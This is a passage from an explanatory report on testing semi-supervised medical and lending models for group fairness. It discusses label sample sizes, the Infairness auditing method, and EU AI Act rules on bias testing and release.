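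The next step is to compare the pool with the target data. The company can count patients by age, sex and region if it has the records. It can also train a simple classifier to tell pool photographs from photographs taken in the mobile clinics. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. If it is right 95% of the time, the sets differ, though perhaps only in the camera used. Even if the photographs look alike, the mix of diseases may differ. To check this, the company needs past diagnosis rates from the clinics or a labelled sample.

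Then it trains the labels-only baseline, which should differ from the semi-supervised model only in not using the pool. It should tune both models with equal care, because a poorly tuned baseline makes the pool look more useful than it is. In the hospital task, altering the labelled images alone raised the baseline by 11 points. The baseline can also fail the test, since leaving out the pool doesn't make a model safe for a new population.

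The main comparison uses a random sample of target photographs, which doctors grade without seeing either model's answers. The company should use this sample only for this comparison. If it also uses these labels to pick the confidence threshold, the test result will overstate how well the model performs.

For each group, the company should report true-positive and false-positive rates as well as accuracy. In an example adapted from Wang and Russakovsky, a model has to recognise whether a person is painting, and it is always right about men. Of 40 women, 30 are painting. One version of the model misses six of the 30 but labels the other ten women correctly. Another finds all 30 but also labels six of the other ten as painting. Both versions are 85% accurate for women. In the first, the true-positive rate is 20 points lower for women than for men, and the false-positive rate is the same. In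 the second, the true-positive rate is the same, and the false-positive rate is 60 points higher for women. A clinic would care a great deal whether its model misses disease in one group or raises false alarms in it.

Both models need several training runs because group differences vary so much between runs. Wang and Russakovsky add that error bars can be computed even for a model that comes out the same every time, by resampling the test set or changing the split between training and test data. The company will install only one of its trained models, so it should test that one as well as report the average.

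If a group has lost accuracy, the pseudo-labels may show why. The company can compare the share of photographs that cleared the confidence threshold in each group, and check the share of each grade among them against the doctors' grades for a random sample of the pool. If 90% of one region's photographs passed and only 30% of another's, the loss probably began with that difference. This check can't replace the test, because pseudo-labels can be balanced and still be wrong.

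The company should set the release rule before anyone sees the results, because with several groups, measures and runs, people can nearly always find some way to describe the outcome as a success. It has to repeat the comparison after each retraining, since training on new pseudo-labels produces a new model.

### How many labels it takes

The number of labels needed depends on what the test has to show. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for models that are right about 80% of the time. The last column compares two models on the same examples and assumes that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the examples.

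| Test examples per group | One group's accuracy | Gap between two groups | Change between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 | ±22 | ±12 |
| 100 | ±8 | ±11 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±4 | ±6 | ±3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Testing both models on the same photographs narrows the margin for the change, because the photographs on which they agree cancel out. With separate sets of 100 photographs, that margin would be ±11 instead of ±6.

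These numbers apply to each group, and a random sample may include only a handful of people from a small one. The company can draw 100 patients at random from each group and weight the groups by their true shares to calculate overall accuracy. Rare diseases are harder to sample this way because nobody knows who has one until a doctor has looked. If 5% of patients have severe disease, a random sample of 400 includes about 20 of them. If the model detects 80% of severe cases, the margin on that figure is about ±18 points. A random sample would need about 2,000 labeled patients to include 100 severe cases.

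The number of labels needed also depends on the release rule, which determines who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the company releases the semi-supervised model unless the test shows a statistically significant loss for some group. With 100 examples from a group that has lost five points, the test would detect the loss only about 36% of the time. This rule therefore gives a company that wants to release its model an incentive to collect few labels.

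The opposite rule is to release the model only if the test rules out a loss of more than, say, five points in every group. This is much safer, but the test needs about 310 examples per group to give a model that has lost nothing an 80% chance of passing, or about 870 if the limit is three points. With five groups and an 80% chance for each, such a model would pass in all of them only about a third of the time. This rule seems right for a cancer test, where the company can fall back on the labels-only baseline if that does well enough, but it would be excessive for sorting holiday photographs.

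Testing on the target data can require hundreds more labels, which is difficult because people choose semi-supervised learning when labels are scarce. According to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, a trained annotator takes between 2 and 15 minutes to label a medical image, so 400 images would take between 13 and 100 hours. A small clinic would find that expense harder to cover than a company that sells the model to many clinics.

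It is harder to decide whether to use those labels for training instead. Doubling the labelled set from 400 to 800 would probably improve the model, perhaps for every group, but no labels would be left to test whether it had. A developer can get some of the benefit of each use by testing on the new labels first, then adding them to the training set for the next version, which will need a fresh test sample.

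### Auditing with few labels

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) introduces Infairness, a method that makes audits on a small test set more informative by also using unlabelled data.

Suppose a model flags patients who may have depression, and an auditor wants to know its true-positive rate for one group, which is the share of depressed patients it flags. Doctors have reviewed 100 patients from that group. The model flagged 20 of them, of whom 14 were depressed, and missed 6 depressed patients among the other 80. It therefore flagged 14 of the 20 depressed patients, so the estimated true-positive rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

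Infairness works separately within each group:

1. On the labelled patients, fit a curve that estimates the probability of depression from the model's score, the model's decision and any other recorded information, such as age.
2. Use the curve to give each unlabelled patient a probability.
3. Divide the sum of the probabilities for flagged patients by the sum for all patients.

If the model flags 1,000 of 5,000 unlabelled patients, with an average probability of 0.7 for the flagged and 0.075 for the rest, the probabilities sum to 700 for the flagged patients and 1,000 for all patients, so the estimate is again 70%. But the share of patients flagged is now estimated from 5,000 people instead of 100. By the paper's formula, the margin falls to about ±17 points even if the score is no more informative than whether a patient was flagged. It falls further if higher scores among flagged patients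 do mean a higher chance of depression.

The researchers proved that the estimate approaches the truth as the labelled set grows, even if the curve has the wrong shape. This is because the fit includes the model's decision, so the average probability for flagged labelled patients has to match the share of them who are depressed, apart from the effect of a small penalty that steadies the fit. The same holds for unflagged labelled patients. The researchers' proof that the estimate is more precise than the labels alone covers only curves of the right shape.

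In simulations with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases, adding the unlabelled data roughly halved the mean squared error for the gap in true-positive rates, compared with using the labels alone. For the gap in the share of flagged people who really have the condition, the error fell only by a factor of 1.2. This is as expected, because knowing how many people the model flags gives little information about how many of them are ill. Confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. An earlier method that also used unlabelled data was badly biased in one of the two simulations.

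The researchers then audited a depression model on hospital records from 416 labelled and 26,925 unlabelled patients. The gain was again greatest for true-positive rates. The variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients fell by 64%, which would have taken about 1,140 labels without the unlabelled records.

The paper also reports that Infairness found an accuracy gap that the labels alone would have missed. Infairness estimated that the model was 9.0 points more accurate for non-white patients (interval 0.5 to 17.4), while the labels alone gave 8.5 points (interval −0.6 to 17.6). The estimates are almost the same, but only the first interval excludes zero. The audit also made 28 comparisons, covering seven measures for each of four attributes, and that many would produce one or two significant results on average even if there were no real gaps. The result is better evidence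 that Infairness narrows intervals than that this gap is real.

The method can't give reliable estimates for a very small group. About 112 of the labelled patients were non-white, and about 18% of non-white patients had depression, so the true-positive rate for that group depends on roughly 20 people.

The audit method's assumptions matter more for semi-supervised models than for others. The labelled patients must be a simple random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. A test set with equal numbers of each disease grade breaks this condition, and so does one in which doctors labelled the clearest cases first. The researchers describe extensions to other ways of sampling as work in progress. The audit data must also be separate from the training data. A company that trained on a pool of target photographs can't reuse that pool for the audit, because the model has already learned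 from its own guesses about those images, so it should hold some photographs back from the start. The method so far handles only two groups at a time.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets don't record ethnic origin or sex, and a developer may not be allowed to collect this information. A company can still compare results across groups that are not sensitive, such as clinics, cameras or regions, without asking patients anything. Those comparisons would have caught the failure in the new hospital.

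Wang and Russakovsky think it is best for people to state their own personal attributes. An ordinary test needs this only from the few hundred people in the test sample, who can be asked when they agree to take part. Infairness also needs it from everyone in the unlabelled data, which can mean tens of thousands of people. It therefore saves doctors' time but requires far more personal information, and a developer who has to collect the attribute from scratch may find it easier to pay for more labels. Guessing the group from names or addresses avoids asking, but it usually makes gaps look smaller than they are, as with the auditor who inferred people's groups.

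European data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health and some other matters, though not to age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, contains an exception for bias testing. Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must use pseudonyms or similar protections, control access, record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't oblige them to check for bias.

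Two of the conditions are hard to reconcile with this assessment. No other party may receive or access the data, which could stop a hospital from sending patients' ethnic origin to the company that built the model or to an outside auditor, so the hospital might have to run the test itself. Because of the duty to delete the data, a company may also have to collect it again after the next retraining.

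### After release

A test measures one model on one population at one time. A clinic may buy a new camera the following month, or begin to screen younger people. Even thorough testing before release can't detect such changes, so someone has to keep labelling a few cases afterwards.

Small samples can reveal only large changes in accuracy. If doctors grade 50 random cases a month and the model is about 80% accurate, the monthly margin of error is ±11 points for all patients together, and wider for any one group. Pooling cases narrows the margin to ±4 points, but takes eight months. Methods that combine model-made labels with a few human ones, like the risk monitoring mentioned earlier, can shorten the wait. The cases must be a random sample, and the doctors should grade them without seeing the model's answer, because seeing it may make them more likely to agree. If the company then trains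 the next version on labels that doctors copied from the model, the new version will be learning from the model's own predictions, as in self-training.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly apply to providers, the companies or people that develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use. Annex III of the Act lists scoring a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Software that detects disease would usually qualify as high-risk under Annex I, as part of a regulated medical product.

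According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and may also test them in real-world conditions. This is close to a release rule set in advance, but it doesn't require a comparison with a baseline trained only on labeled data, so a provider could comply without learning how the unlabeled pool affected each group.

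The amended text of Article 10, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage the origin of their data and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

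Pseudo-labels seem to fall under these rules, since assigning them is a kind of labelling. It is less clear how many wrong ones a provider may accept. The article also allows datasets to meet the requirements in combination, so a provider could argue that a large, varied pool makes up for an unrepresentative labelled set. In the lending simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, however, the most representative training data did not produce the best scorecard, which is a reason not to rely on that argument.

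According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. This rule would not cover a model that trained on its own pseudo-labels once, before release. Article 10 is broader. It requires providers to examine data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A lender that retrains its scorecard every quarter on rejected applicants it has labelled itself should probably assume that both apply. Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, though it doesn't expressly ask for accuracy by group.

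The reasoning behind these duties matches the theory of amplification fairly well. A recital in the AI Act describes biases in historical data that tend to grow and amplify existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recitals explain the law but don't create duties.

As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is uncertain whether retraining on a new pool would count as such a change. The exception that allows sensitive data in bias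 tests already applies, so providers can prepare.

Providers also lack detailed technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Until the other standards are published, each provider has to decide for itself how many labels are enough.

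Deman (2026) argues in a thesis that the Act is best understood as product-safety law, which treats bias as a technical fault and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act treats emergent bias, which arises once a system is in use. The EU's existing non-discrimination law still determines whether a model discriminates unlawfully, so a lender could lose in court even if its scorecard passed every test before release.
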